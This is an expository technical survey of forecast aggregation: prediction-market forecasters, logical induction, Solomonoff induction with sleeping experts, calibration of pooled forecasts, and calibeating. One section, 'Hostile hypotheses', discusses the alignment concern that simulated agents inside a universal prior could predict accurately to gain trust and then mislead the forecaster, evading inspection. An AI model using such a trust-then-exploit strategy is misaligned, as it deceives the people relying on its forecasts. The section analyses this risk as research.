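Kosoy builds the forecaster as a prediction market. Gamblers bet on future observations, and the market's prices are the forecast. The forecaster looks for prices at which the gamblers as a group can't make a profit, whatever happens next.

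With a single bit, such a price is easy to find. Suppose a share pays 1 if the next bit is 1 and nothing otherwise. At price *p*, one gambler buys 0.9 − *p* shares and another buys 0.5 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.7, the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the gamblers overall want to buy at every price below 1, the forecaster sets the price at 1, where a buyer can't gain. If they want to sell at every price above 0, it sets the price at 0. Otherwise, if total demand varies continuously with the price, it is zero at some price in between. Without continuity, demand could jump past zero, as it would for a gambler who bought at any price below 0.5 and sold at 0.5 or above. For forecasts of whole sequences, Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem instead of this search for a zero. The method is closely related to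 the defensive forecasting that Chernov and Vovk apply to sleeping experts.

Even if the gamblers as a group never profit, one could win forever while others lose forever, so Kosoy adds budgets. The market runs copies of each gambler with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no copy can lose more than its budget plus its past winnings. The market also scales down the bets of gamblers further along the list. This limits the total that all the gamblers could ever lose to about 2.7, so no gambler can win an unlimited amount from the others.

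The remaining step is to find gamblers who make money if a given model is true, and this step relies on convexity. If the forecast lies outside a convex set of distributions, some bet has a positive expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Without convexity there may be no such bet. For example, suppose a model implies that the next bit is already certain but leaves open whether it is 0 or 1. The set then contains only two distributions, and a forecast of 0.5 lies outside it, but no bet at that price makes money in both cases.

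Each of these gamblers has a tolerance ε and bets nothing while the forecast is within ε of the model's set. Outside that range, it may bet more the further away the forecast is. It also waits until its earlier bets are nearly settled before placing another, to limit how much it has at stake at once. If the model is true, the expected gain on each bet is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Kosoy shows that such a gambler avoids unlimited debt with probability 1, and that its winnings would grow without limit if the total amount it bet did. The market rules out unlimited winnings, so the total amount bet must be finite, and the forecast's distance from the set must end up at most ε or arbitrarily close to ε. Gamblers with tolerances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on together force the distance to zero.

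The copying rule gives a simpler version of the same argument. Let *p* be the price of a share that pays 1 if the next odd-numbered bit copies its predecessor, and let a gambler buy 1 − *p* shares each time. The gambler gains (1 − *p*)² on every such bit and never loses. If the market limits the gambler's total gain to 10, the price can be below 0.9 on at most 1,000 occasions. However, this argument doesn't limit how late those occasions come.

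### From sleeping experts to logical induction

Kosoy adapted the market from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which uses it to give probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved or refuted them. The idea grew partly out of sleeping experts. Scott Garrabrant recounts in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he was looking for an algorithm that could give sensible probabilities to statements whose truth looks random to any fast program, such as whether a huge number produced by a certain function begins with the digit 1. In November 2015 he presented a solution that combined many hypotheses, each of which could sleep on any day when it gave no probabilities.

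Garrabrant was also trying to make the probabilities logically consistent in the long run. In February 2016 he noticed that a market would achieve both goals if no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees the prices each day and chooses when to bet could make unlimited returns. Jessica Taylor pointed out that they could use continuity to construct such a market, and the two of them showed the same day that it was possible.

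In the published version, a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The *logical induction criterion* requires, roughly, that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the market prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for every large *n*, although only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells one share in each of these statements gains 15 cents nine times out of ten and loses 85 cents otherwise, an average profit of 5 cents per share. Under the criterion, this profit can't grow forever, so the price has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the criterion, including a form of calibration.

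A trader that deals only in digits of π is a specialist, but it has more freedom than the specialists in the regret theorems because it sees the price first and decides how much to stake. Choosing when to trade helps the market here, because a trader that trades only when a price is wrong makes money by correcting it. This assumes that traders trade for profit. One that trades to move a price instead can do so for as long as it can afford the losses.

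### Solomonoff induction and hypotheses that defer

*Solomonoff induction*, a more familiar ideal of prediction, applies Bayes' rule to every computer program that could have produced the data. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But in the copying sequence, the even-numbered bits may follow no computable distribution, in which case none of the hypotheses is true.

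Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, asked whether Solomonoff induction still learns to predict the copied bits. The answer depends on whether the mixture is normalised. Some programs never produce another bit, so the probabilities that the ordinary mixture gives to 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that the sequence stops. The normalised version rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1.

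The normalised version does learn the copied bits. More generally, suppose that a computable specialist, which either predicts the next bit or abstains, predicts infinitely often and is never wrong. The probability that the normalised mixture gives to the correct bit then tends to 1 on the rounds when the specialist predicts. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of labelling images of handwritten characters, where a simple rule may link each image to its label even if no simple rule produces the images.

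When a sequence contains copied bits, the probability that the ordinary mixture gives them need not converge to 1. Lattimore and colleagues show this by first building a string with a short recipe. Whenever the mixture gives one continuation a probability above 2^(−*n*), the recipe adds the other bit, and it stops when neither continuation is above that level. Anyone who knows *n* can follow the recipe, and describing *n* = 100 takes only about 13 bits. Constants aside, the mixture therefore gives the finished string a probability of at least 2^(−13), but gives its two continuations together at most 2^(−99). Nearly all the probability is on the sequence stopping there. Joining such strings together and doubling every bit gives a sequence on which the probability of the copied bit never settles at 1. That probability still stays above some positive constant. The missing probability goes to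 the sequence stopping rather than to the wrong bit, and Lattimore and colleagues note that the ordinary mixture can still be used to predict the bits.

Their positive result leaves open what happens when a specialist's rule gives probabilities instead of certain predictions, and when it abstains by running forever. In the second case, nobody can tell whether the rule is abstaining or still computing a prediction.

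A specialist would be easier to include if a hypothesis could copy the mixture's forecast whenever it made no prediction of its own, as sleeping specialists do in Koolen and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation. But a program in Solomonoff's mixture can't compute the mixture's forecast. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) trace the difficulty to programs that run forever. The predictor needs a device called a halting oracle to detect them, and a halting oracle works only for machines that don't have one, so the predictor is more powerful than any of its hypotheses.

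A *reflective oracle* removes this gap. It answers questions of the form "does machine *T*, given input *x*, output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even when *T* uses the same oracle. Its answer must be correct when the probability is above or below *p*, but may be random when the two are equal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with a "liar" machine, which queries the oracle on whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers "yes", the machine outputs 0, and if it always answers "no", the machine outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

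A program can narrow down the probability of any machine's next output by asking about different values of *p*. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes how the same search fills in the probability lost to programs that get stuck, consistently even when one machine runs another. The mixture can then be one of its own hypotheses. Garrabrant noticed in 2015 that this lets a hypothesis sleep by deferring to the mixture's prediction.

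Chiang and Wyeth prove loss bounds for mixtures compared with experts that take turns predicting. For the ordinary mixture, the comparison is with simple experts that each predict their own stretch of the data independently of the others. With a reflective oracle, they prove a stronger bound, which holds for any sequence of observations and lets every expert use the whole past. Apart from a constant, the mixture's extra log loss is then at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times the total length in bits of the shortest descriptions of the experts and of the schedule for switching between them. If three experts take 100 bits each to describe and the schedule takes 50, the extra loss is at most about 243 plus the constant.

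The bound extends to infinitely many switches if the schedule is simple, as it is for the copied bits. Chiang and Wyeth take the ordinary mixture's failure on the copied bits as evidence, though not proof, that it can't handle infinitely many switches. Normalising alone fixes that failure, which weakens this evidence. In February 2026 they added a note that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had apparently already known of the connection with sleeping experts.

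Koolen and colleagues show that a practical algorithm can use the same idea when somebody supplies the list of experts. Their algorithm is meant for data on which a few models out of many take turns predicting best. Each specialist combines one model with one pattern of waking and sleeping. There are infinitely many patterns, but with suitable starting weights the algorithm needs to store only two numbers per model. Suppose three models out of 100,000 take turns over 100 stretches in 10,000 rounds. If the algorithm is tuned to these numbers in advance, its regret against the best such arrangement is at most about 1,210. The bound is about 1,700 for a method that can't exploit the fact that the same few models keep returning.

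Running Bayes' rule on every possible arrangement would lower the bound to about 690, but this is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The practical algorithm does worse mainly because its specialists don't coordinate, so every switch adds to the regret twice, once for the model that falls asleep and once for the one that wakes.

### Hostile hypotheses

When Kosoy first sketched a market for incomplete models, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected that it seemed to inherit a problem of universal priors. A prior that covers every program also covers programs that simulate intelligent agents with aims of their own. Such an agent could predict accurately for a long time to gain weight, then mislead the forecaster when the stakes were high. This is another case of building trust to exploit it, except that nobody chose to consult this expert, which is included only because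 the prior covers every program.

Kosoy agreed that incomplete models don't help with this, and doubted that any solution exists at the same level of abstraction. Kosoy suggested designing a better-informed prior instead, for example by using knowledge of neurobiology when an AI system has to learn what people value. Christiano replied that he saw no similar remedy for a system's beliefs about its environment or mathematics. Kosoy was also sceptical of relying on inspection, since an attacker who can manipulate the system's beliefs can also shape what an inspector sees. Experience with weaker systems would also be of little use, because the problem arises only in systems that can reason in detail about such attackers.

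The market's budgets don't solve the problem. A gambler is allowed to lose its past winnings as well as its budget, so one that has bet well for years can spend a lot pushing a single price to a false value. The budget limits the gambler's losses, but not the harm done when somebody acts on the price. Unlike schemes that query a trusted source when predictors disagree, the market also cannot check a forecast before the outcome is known.

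### Limits and finite systems

Any forecaster that satisfies Kosoy's theorem would still satisfy it if its first million forecasts were nonsense, because a limit doesn't depend on any finite number of terms. For the same reason, no finite test of a real system could show that its forecasts converge. The bound for SBayes, in contrast, holds after every round.

Kosoy gives no convergence rate and leaves computing time out of the analysis. Lattimore and colleagues list a rate among their open problems. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that a computer could run in principle, but they say its convergence bounds are poor and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

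Chiang and Wyeth's bound applies to finite sequences, but its size depends on how many bits it takes to describe the experts, which varies with the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses this as a known problem with Solomonoff's prior, along with the usual reply that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. That convergence helps little over short periods. If one language needs 1,000 more bits than another to describe the same expert, the bound rises by 693, while always answering 0.5 on 100 yes-or-no questions gives a total log loss of only 69.

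*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) recounts a proof that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. But the program can't in general indicate when its guesses have settled, so anyone who stops it may be relying on an answer that would have changed later.

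## Statistical results: why pooling calibrated forecasts loses calibration

An aggregator such as SBayes, whose forecast is a linear pool of the awake specialists' probabilities, can lose calibration through the averaging itself. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that linear averaging of well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved a similar result for probabilities of single events. They showed that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two forecasts with positive weight sometimes differ. These theorems assume that forecasts and outcomes come from some joint probability distribution, with no adversary.

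### Two forecasters with separate evidence

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters each have an instrument that is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. The two instruments' errors are independent. Each forecaster gives a 0.8 probability of rain if her instrument indicates rain and 0.2 if it doesn't, so both are calibrated.

On a wet day, both instruments point to rain with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. On a dry day, both do so with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Wet and dry days are equally common, so when both forecasters say 0.8, the probability of rain is

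$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.04}=\frac{0.64}{0.68}\approx 0.94.$$

The average of the two forecasts is still 0.8. Over 1,000 typical days, an equally weighted pool does as follows:

| Forecasts | Days | Pool | Wet days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 340 | 0.8 | 320 | 0.94 |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 320 | 0.5 | 160 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.2 | 340 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.06 |

The pool is *underconfident*, meaning its forecasts are less extreme than the evidence justifies. Better weights can't fix this, because every weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8.

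The general result for two forecasters takes only a few lines. Let *Y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let *P* = *wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₂ be the pool. On days when a calibrated forecaster says 0.8, *Y* averages 0.8, so the product of forecast and outcome averages 0.8². Over all days, E[*p*ᵢ*Y*] therefore equals E[*p*ᵢ²] for each forecaster. Taking the weighted average of these two equations and subtracting E[*P*²] gives

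$$E[P(Y-P)] = w(1-w)\,E[(p_1-p_2)^2].$$

If the pool were calibrated, the left-hand side would be zero, but the right-hand side is positive whenever both forecasters have some weight and sometimes differ. Since *Y* − *P* averages zero over all days, a positive value means that it tends to rain more often than the pool forecasts when the forecast is high, and less often when it is low. This doesn't hold for every forecast. In the table, it rains on exactly half of the days when the pool's forecast is 0.5.

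The correction should move the pool away from the base rate, which isn't always 0.5. If the two forecasters have independent evidence, the correct odds are the product of their odds divided by the prior odds. In the example this is 4 × 4 / 1 = 16, or a probability of 0.94. If it rained on 90% of days, a calibrated forecast of 0.8 would be evidence of dry weather. Two such forecasts with independent evidence would give odds of 4 × 4 / 9, or a probability of 0.64, so raising the pool above 0.8 would make it worse.

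### When the pool needs no correction

Now suppose both forecasters read the same instrument. They always agree, so the pool repeats their forecast, and it rains on 80% of the days when they say 0.8. The theorem doesn't apply because the forecasts never differ. Raising 0.8 to 0.94 here would add 0.11 to the aggregator's expected log loss on those days. If the evidence were independent, leaving the forecast at 0.8 would add 0.08.

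When both forecasters say 0.8, the aggregator sees the same two numbers whether they use independent instruments or share one, so no fixed correction suits both cases. The forecasters' history helps tell the cases apart, because forecasters with independent instruments disagree on 32% of days and those with a shared instrument never do. Real forecasters are usually somewhere between these two cases. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, note that combined forecasts usually come from overlapping information and similar methods.

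A pool can also be well calibrated because its members are overconfident. Suppose the forecasters with separate instruments said 0.94 instead of 0.8 and 0.06 instead of 0.2. Their average would then be 0.94, 0.5 or 0.06, which matches the frequencies in the table. Correcting each forecaster's overconfidence before averaging would make the pool underconfident. In data from training exercises, Hora found that averaging overconfident experts' forecasts improved calibration rapidly up to five or six experts, and only modestly beyond that.

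### Disagreement and the size of the error

The more the experts disagree, the more underconfident the pool is, as Krüger (2026) shows in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, first posted in 2024. For two experts and the Brier score, Krüger's measure of disagreement is *D* = *w*(1 − *w*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)². It enters twice:

- The pool's actual Brier score is lower than the experts' average score by *D*.
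- A forecaster who says *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) if the forecast is right. For the pool, this expected score is higher than the experts' average by *D*.

If each expert's actual score matches its expected score on average, the pool's actual score is therefore better than its expected score by twice the average of *D*. In the rain example, each forecaster's expected and actual Brier scores are both 0.160. The pool's expected score is 0.189 and its actual score is 0.131, a gap of 0.058, which is twice the average disagreement of 0.029. Krüger proves this for fixed weights and for a family of scores that includes the Brier score but not log loss.

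So pooling improves accuracy even though it harms calibration. The pool's score of 0.131 is much better than either forecaster's 0.160, though worse than the 0.118 of a forecaster who sees both instruments. An aggregator judged only by its score could therefore look successful while its probabilities were systematically wrong.

In the rain example, all of the pool's error falls on days when its members agree. Disagreement on a given day therefore doesn't mean that the pool needs more correction that day, but it does indicate that the members have separate evidence.

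For a quantity such as temperature, the forecast is a whole distribution, and disagreement between experts widens the pooled distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, measure this with the *probability integral transform*, the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. A calibrated forecast's transforms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If the variance is smaller, outcomes fall too often near the middle of the forecast distribution, which means the distribution is too wide. The pool's transform is the weighted average of the experts' transforms. If the experts are calibrated but their transforms aren't perfectly correlated, averaging reduces the variance below 1/12.

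Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who shared one piece of information and each had one other piece that the others lacked. In 500 test cases, the individual forecasters' variances were between 0.081 and 0.086, while the linear pool's was 0.066. The pool was still more accurate than the best individual forecaster, with an average log loss of 1.922 against 1.992.

### The beta-transformed pool

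One repair is to pass the pool's probability through an adjustable curve. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed the *beta-transformed linear pool*,

$$p=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i\Big),\qquad B_{\alpha,\beta}(x)=\frac{\int_0^x t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}\,dt}{\int_0^1 t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}\,dt}.$$

The aggregator fits the weights and the two positive parameters α and β to past forecasts and outcomes. Setting α = β = 1 leaves the linear pool unchanged. With α = β = 3, the curve turns 0.8 into 0.942, keeps 0.5 the same and turns 0.2 into 0.058, which almost exactly recalibrates the pool in the rain example. If the forecasters share an instrument, the right setting is α = β = 1.

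For distributions, the beta pool applies the same curve to the linear pool's cumulative probabilities. In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, this brought the variance of the transform to 0.084 and the log loss down to 1.886. Gneiting and Ranjan also prove that the beta pool is "flexibly dispersive", meaning that for continuous forecasts and outcomes covering the same range, some setting of α and β gives the transform a variance of exactly 1/12. The linear pool lacks this property because it can't narrow forecasts that are already too wide.

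Being flexibly dispersive is weaker than being calibrated, since values can have a variance of 1/12 without being evenly spread. The theorem guarantees only that the beta pool has the right variance, though Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, infer from it that the pool will be calibrated. They also propose a pool that averages the forecasts on the scale of normal quantiles, then shifts and rescales the result. They prove that this pool is flexibly dispersive too, so it has the same limitation.

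### The logarithmic pool

The *logarithmic pool* averages log odds instead of probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If the weights add up to 1, two forecasts of 0.8 still give 0.8, so the pool is as underconfident as the linear one on those days. If each weight is 1, the log odds are ln 4 + ln 4 = ln 16, which gives the correct probability of 0.94. The weights should add up to 2 when the two forecasters have independent evidence, and to 1 when they have the same evidence.

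Gneiting and Ranjan report that in 1995 Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera studied a broad class of such pools whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They proved in several special cases that these pools can't give the correct combined probability for distinct experts who each make the best use of their own information, and conjectured that this holds much more generally. Gneiting and Ranjan prove a version for continuous quantities. They also show that a pool based on normal quantiles can be exactly right for two experts with independent evidence if both weights are greater than 1.

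*Aggregating forecasts* discusses a version of the logarithmic pool that multiplies the average log odds by a fitted factor. On real forecasts, it had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the ordinary logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed pool. The estimated range for the best factor was 1.161 to 3.921. In the rain example, the factor would be 2 for separate instruments and 1 for a shared one.

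The logarithmic pool also lets any expert with positive weight force the pooled probability to 0 by reporting 0, as long as no other expert reports 1.

### Quantile averaging

Another repair works on quantities such as temperature. It averages the forecasters' medians, then their 90th percentiles, and so on for every percentile:

$$Q(u)=\sum_i w_i F_i^{-1}(u),\qquad 0<u<1,$$

where *F*ᵢ⁻¹(*u*) is the value that forecaster *i* expects the outcome to stay below with probability *u*. It has no useful counterpart for yes-or-no events, whose quantiles can only be 0 or 1.

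Suppose tomorrow's temperature differs from its long-run average by the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows the first part, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each gives a normal distribution centred on the part she knows, with a variance of 2, and both forecasts are calibrated. The linear pool has an average variance of 2.5, but the squared error around its centre averages only 1.5, so the pool is too wide. The quantile average has the same centre and a variance of 2, which is closer to 1.5 but still too wide.

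The pooled distribution is also centred in the wrong place, which narrowing it can't fix. If each forecaster knows of a different one-degree rise, both pools are centred on one degree above normal. The two rises add up, so the correct forecast is centred on two degrees above normal, with a variance of 1.

Krüger proves that this holds more generally, assuming that the outcome sometimes falls between the experts' quantiles and using a score that extends the Brier score to whole distributions. Averaging the quantiles of realistic forecasts still gives an underconfident forecast, though on average it is at least as confident as the linear pool. The quantile average is not fully calibrated even if every expert is, meaning that nobody who knew only an expert's forecast could improve on it.

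### Corrections that change over time

All these repairs fit their parameters to past data, so they can go wrong if the relationship between the experts changes. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, let the correction change too. They compare three ways of choosing the correcting curve:

- A *fixed* curve is fitted to all past outcomes and refitted occasionally.
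- A *score-driven* curve moves a little after each outcome, in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast.
- A *shape-reading* curve adds a small neural network that looks at the pool's current width, skew and tails before the outcome arrives.

The beta curve couldn't repair a pool whose errors had two or three humps, whichever way its parameters were chosen. A more flexible spline, tried with the same ways of choosing parameters, removed most of the distortion.

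In one simulation, 20 forecasters alternated between periods of near-agreement and periods of wide disagreement. The errors in the two regimes largely cancelled over the whole sample, so the fixed curve made almost no correction. Compared with the fixed curves, the score-driven curves reduced log loss by 0.07 to 0.09 per period, and the shape-reading curves by 0.09 to 0.12. When the forecasters began to disagree, the shape-reading curves improved on the uncorrected pool by about 0.2 in the first period, while the other curves gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods.

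When the pool's error was constant, the fixed curve was better than the changing ones by 0.015 to 0.022 per period, because a changing correction keeps reacting to noise.

Corrections had mixed results on real data. For monthly returns on nine currencies, the pool of 32 models was already close to calibrated. No correction significantly reduced its log loss, and the fixed spline increased it by about 0.04 a month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. Wu and Griffin prove that a correction's expected gain can't exceed a measure of how far the pool is from calibration, so little improvement was possible. A different combination method gave forecasts that were too wide, and the changing beta curves reduced its log loss by up to 0.05 a month. For US inflation, the pool tended to forecast too high. All six corrections reduced this bias enough to pass the standard tests of an even spread,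 and the fixed beta curve had the lowest log loss.

### What abstention adds

In Wu and Griffin, every forecaster predicts in every period. Krüger mentions forecasters who enter and leave surveys, but only as a reason it can be hard to know which forecasters are better. None of these studies tests how the results carry over to specialists, so that has to be inferred from the theorems.

Suppose one of the two forecasters with separate instruments from the earlier example sleeps on half the days, chosen at random. Over 2,000 days, the pooled forecast is 0.8 on 500 of the days with one forecaster awake, and it rains on 400 of them. The pooled forecast is also 0.8 on 340 of the days with both awake, and it rains on 320 of those. A correction fitted to all 840 days turns 0.8 into 0.86. This matches the overall frequency of rain, so the corrected pool is calibrated on average over these days. But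 it isn't calibrated for either awake set, because 0.86 is too high when one forecaster is awake and too low when both are.

The aggregator could fit a separate correction for each awake set, but ten specialists have 1,023 possible awake sets. If a particular set and a forecast of 0.8 occur together only 25 times, the observed frequency typically differs from the true one by about eight percentage points, which is more than half the difference between 0.80 and 0.94. Grouping the sets by the number of specialists awake would give more data for each correction, but would mix pairs that share an instrument with pairs that don't. Another approach is to use algorithms that guarantee calibration within many overlapping groups without statistical assumptions.

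Adding log odds handles a changing set of awake specialists without adjustment only if the base rate is 0.5, each specialist has a weight of 1, their evidence is independent and their silence carries no information. In that case, one forecast of 0.8 gives 0.8 and two give 0.94. A sleeping specialist adds nothing to the sum, and neither does a forecast of 0.5, so a 50% forecast is equivalent to silence. If two specialists share an instrument, however, the sum counts its evidence twice and gives 0.94 to events that happen 80% of the time.

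A specialist's silence often carries information, because the specialist may be calibrated only on the cases it chooses. Suppose one specialist forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain on 200 days, and it rains on 140 of them. A second specialist is awake on 100 of those days and forecasts 0.5 each time, and it rains on 50. Both have perfect calibration records. On the 100 days when both are awake, the equally weighted pool gives 0.6 but it rains only half the time, so the pool is overconfident rather than underconfident. On the other 100 days, the pool gives the first specialist's 0.7, and it rains on 90.

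The theorem for linear pools doesn't cover this case, because the first specialist isn't calibrated on days when both are awake. The second specialist's presence is evidence of drier weather and its absence is evidence of rain, but an aggregator that rescales the awake specialists' weights and averages their forecasts doesn't use that evidence. Checking each specialist's calibration separately would not reveal the problem.

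## Online guarantees of calibration, overall and within each domain

A correction curve fitted to an aggregator's overall record can't fix errors that cancel across domains. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time in one domain and 20% of the time in another of the same size. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, so the curve would leave it unchanged.

Low regret doesn't guarantee calibration either. Suppose the only expert forecasts 0.6 in the first domain, where the events happen 80% of the time, and 0.4 in the second. An aggregator that copies this expert has zero regret but is miscalibrated. Regret compares the aggregator with the experts' uncorrected forecasts, whereas calibration requires comparing the aggregator's forecasts with relabelled versions of them, such as one that replaces every 0.6 with 0.8. If no relabelling would have lowered its total Brier score, the aggregator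 was calibrated.

### Splitting the Brier score

Sort the rounds into bins, one for each forecast value, and let *ȳ*(*p*) be the frequency of the event in the bin where the forecast was *p*. The average Brier score over *T* rounds is then the sum of two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_t (p_t-y_t)^2=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \big(y_t-\bar y(p_t)\big)^2}_{\text{refinement score}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t \big(p_t-\bar y(p_t)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

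The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each bin, and the calibration error measures how far the forecasts are from the frequencies in their bins. Four forecasters would score as follows in the two domains:

| Forecasts in the 80% and 20% domains | Refinement score | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
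| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The forecaster that always predicts 0.5 puts every round in one bin, so it has the worst refinement score. The other three separate the domains and have the same refinement score, even the one that has the domains reversed.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that a test of expertise should use the whole Brier score, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure can give calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. Randomisation is necessary because an adversary facing a deterministic forecaster can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, so that every forecast is off by at least 0.5.

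### Calibeating one forecaster

With hindsight, we can remove a forecaster's calibration error by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that forecast. If the event happened 80% of the time after forecasts of 0.6 and 20% of the time after forecasts of 0.4, this lowers the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16. Foster and Hart show that an aggregator can do almost as well without hindsight. Each time the forecaster says 0.6, the aggregator announces how often the event happened on the previous occasions when the forecaster said 0.6. They call this "calibeating" because the aggregator beats the forecaster's Brier score by almost the full calibration error.

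The proof rests on an identity for the outcomes *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ in a single bin, where *ȳ*ᵢ is the average of the first *i*:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\bar y_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1-\frac1i\Big)(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2.$$

The left side is the loss with hindsight. The aggregator's loss is the sum on the right without the factors 1 − 1/*i*, so the excess is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is at most ln *n* + 1. With 11 possible forecasts (0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1), the average excess is at most 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. Starting every bin with one imaginary outcome of ½ divides these bounds by four. Foster and Hart also prove that no method can guarantee an excess of a smaller order.

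The bound holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, so it covers a forecaster who misreports on purpose. If she always says 0.9 when she believes 0.7, she does no lasting harm, because the aggregator learns how often the event happens when she says 0.9. Her forecasts needn't be numbers, and a label such as "a red day" would also work. But if she says 0.9 sometimes when she believes 0.9 and sometimes when she believes 0.2, she puts two kinds of day in one bin. The aggregator can't separate them, and the bound guarantees performance only relative to her refinement score, which the mixing has worsened.

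### Calibeating many forecasters

With several forecasters, Foster and Hart's simplest method makes a bin for every combination of forecasts. The combined forecast can then draw on more information than any one forecaster has. In the earlier rain example with two independent instruments, the aggregator learns to forecast 0.94 when both forecasts are 0.8. However, ten forecasters with 11 possible forecasts each would need about 26 billion bins, and most would never receive a second outcome.

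Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, avoid the combinations by splitting the work into two steps:

1. For each forecaster separately, the aggregator keeps a record for every forecast value and replaces the forecast with a corrected one.
2. It then treats the corrected forecasters as experts and combines them with an ordinary expert algorithm.

The bounds for the two steps add up. For *N* forecasters who each use at most *Q* different values, the aggregator's total loss exceeds the refinement score of the best forecaster, summed over the rounds, by an amount of order

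$$\ln N+Q\ln T$$

under the Brier score, log loss or any other mixable loss. Take 1,000 forecasters, 11 forecast values and 10,000 rounds. Combining the corrected forecasters adds at most 3.5 to the total Brier score, by the bound given earlier for always-awake experts or specialists. Correcting them adds at most 28 with Foster and Hart's improved rule. The total is about 0.003 a round.

The number of forecast values therefore matters much more than the number of forecasters, which has little effect. If the forecasters used 1,001 values instead of 11, the correction bound would rise to about 2,600, or 0.26 a round, which is worse than always forecasting 0.5. Rounding the forecasts first reduces the number of bins, but it puts days with different forecasts in the same bin.

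Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ln *N* + *Q* ln(*T*/*Q*), so their method is close to the best possible. Their proof uses the case where the forecasters need no correction, which leaves the ordinary expert problem, and the case where they all give the same forecast, which leaves the aggregator to learn the frequency in each of the *Q* bins. The errors of earlier methods grew in proportion to the number of forecasters or its square root, or as the three-quarters power of the number of rounds.

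This efficiency comes with a weaker guarantee, because the benchmark is now the best single forecaster after correction. In the rain example, both forecasters are already calibrated, so correcting them changes nothing and a linear pool of the two stays underconfident.

Although Chen and colleagues assume that every forecaster predicts in every round, the same two steps work for specialists. The aggregator keeps each specialist's records only for the rounds when that specialist is awake, and uses a sleeping-experts algorithm for the second step. The bounds from the two steps can still be added, with each specialist's refinement score computed over its awake rounds.

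### Calibeating and calibration together

Calibeating doesn't make the aggregator calibrated. Its forecasts are running averages, which can take a new value every day, and a bin with a single outcome always looks badly calibrated. A second aggregator could then calibeat the first, a third could calibeat the second, and so on. Foster and Hart avoid this regress with a randomised method that is both calibeating and calibrated, but its error bound grows with the number of combinations of the forecaster's forecast and the aggregator's.

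Chen and colleagues reduce the error for the Brier score by mixing two tables of corrections to the aggregator's forecasts, which they restrict to a fine grid. A calibration algorithm supplies the first table, with entries such as "replace 0.6 with 0.7". The calibeating algorithm supplies the second, which replaces every forecast with the calibeating algorithm's own. The aggregator takes a weighted mixture of the two tables, finds a probability distribution over forecasts that the mixture leaves unchanged, and draws its forecast from that distribution.

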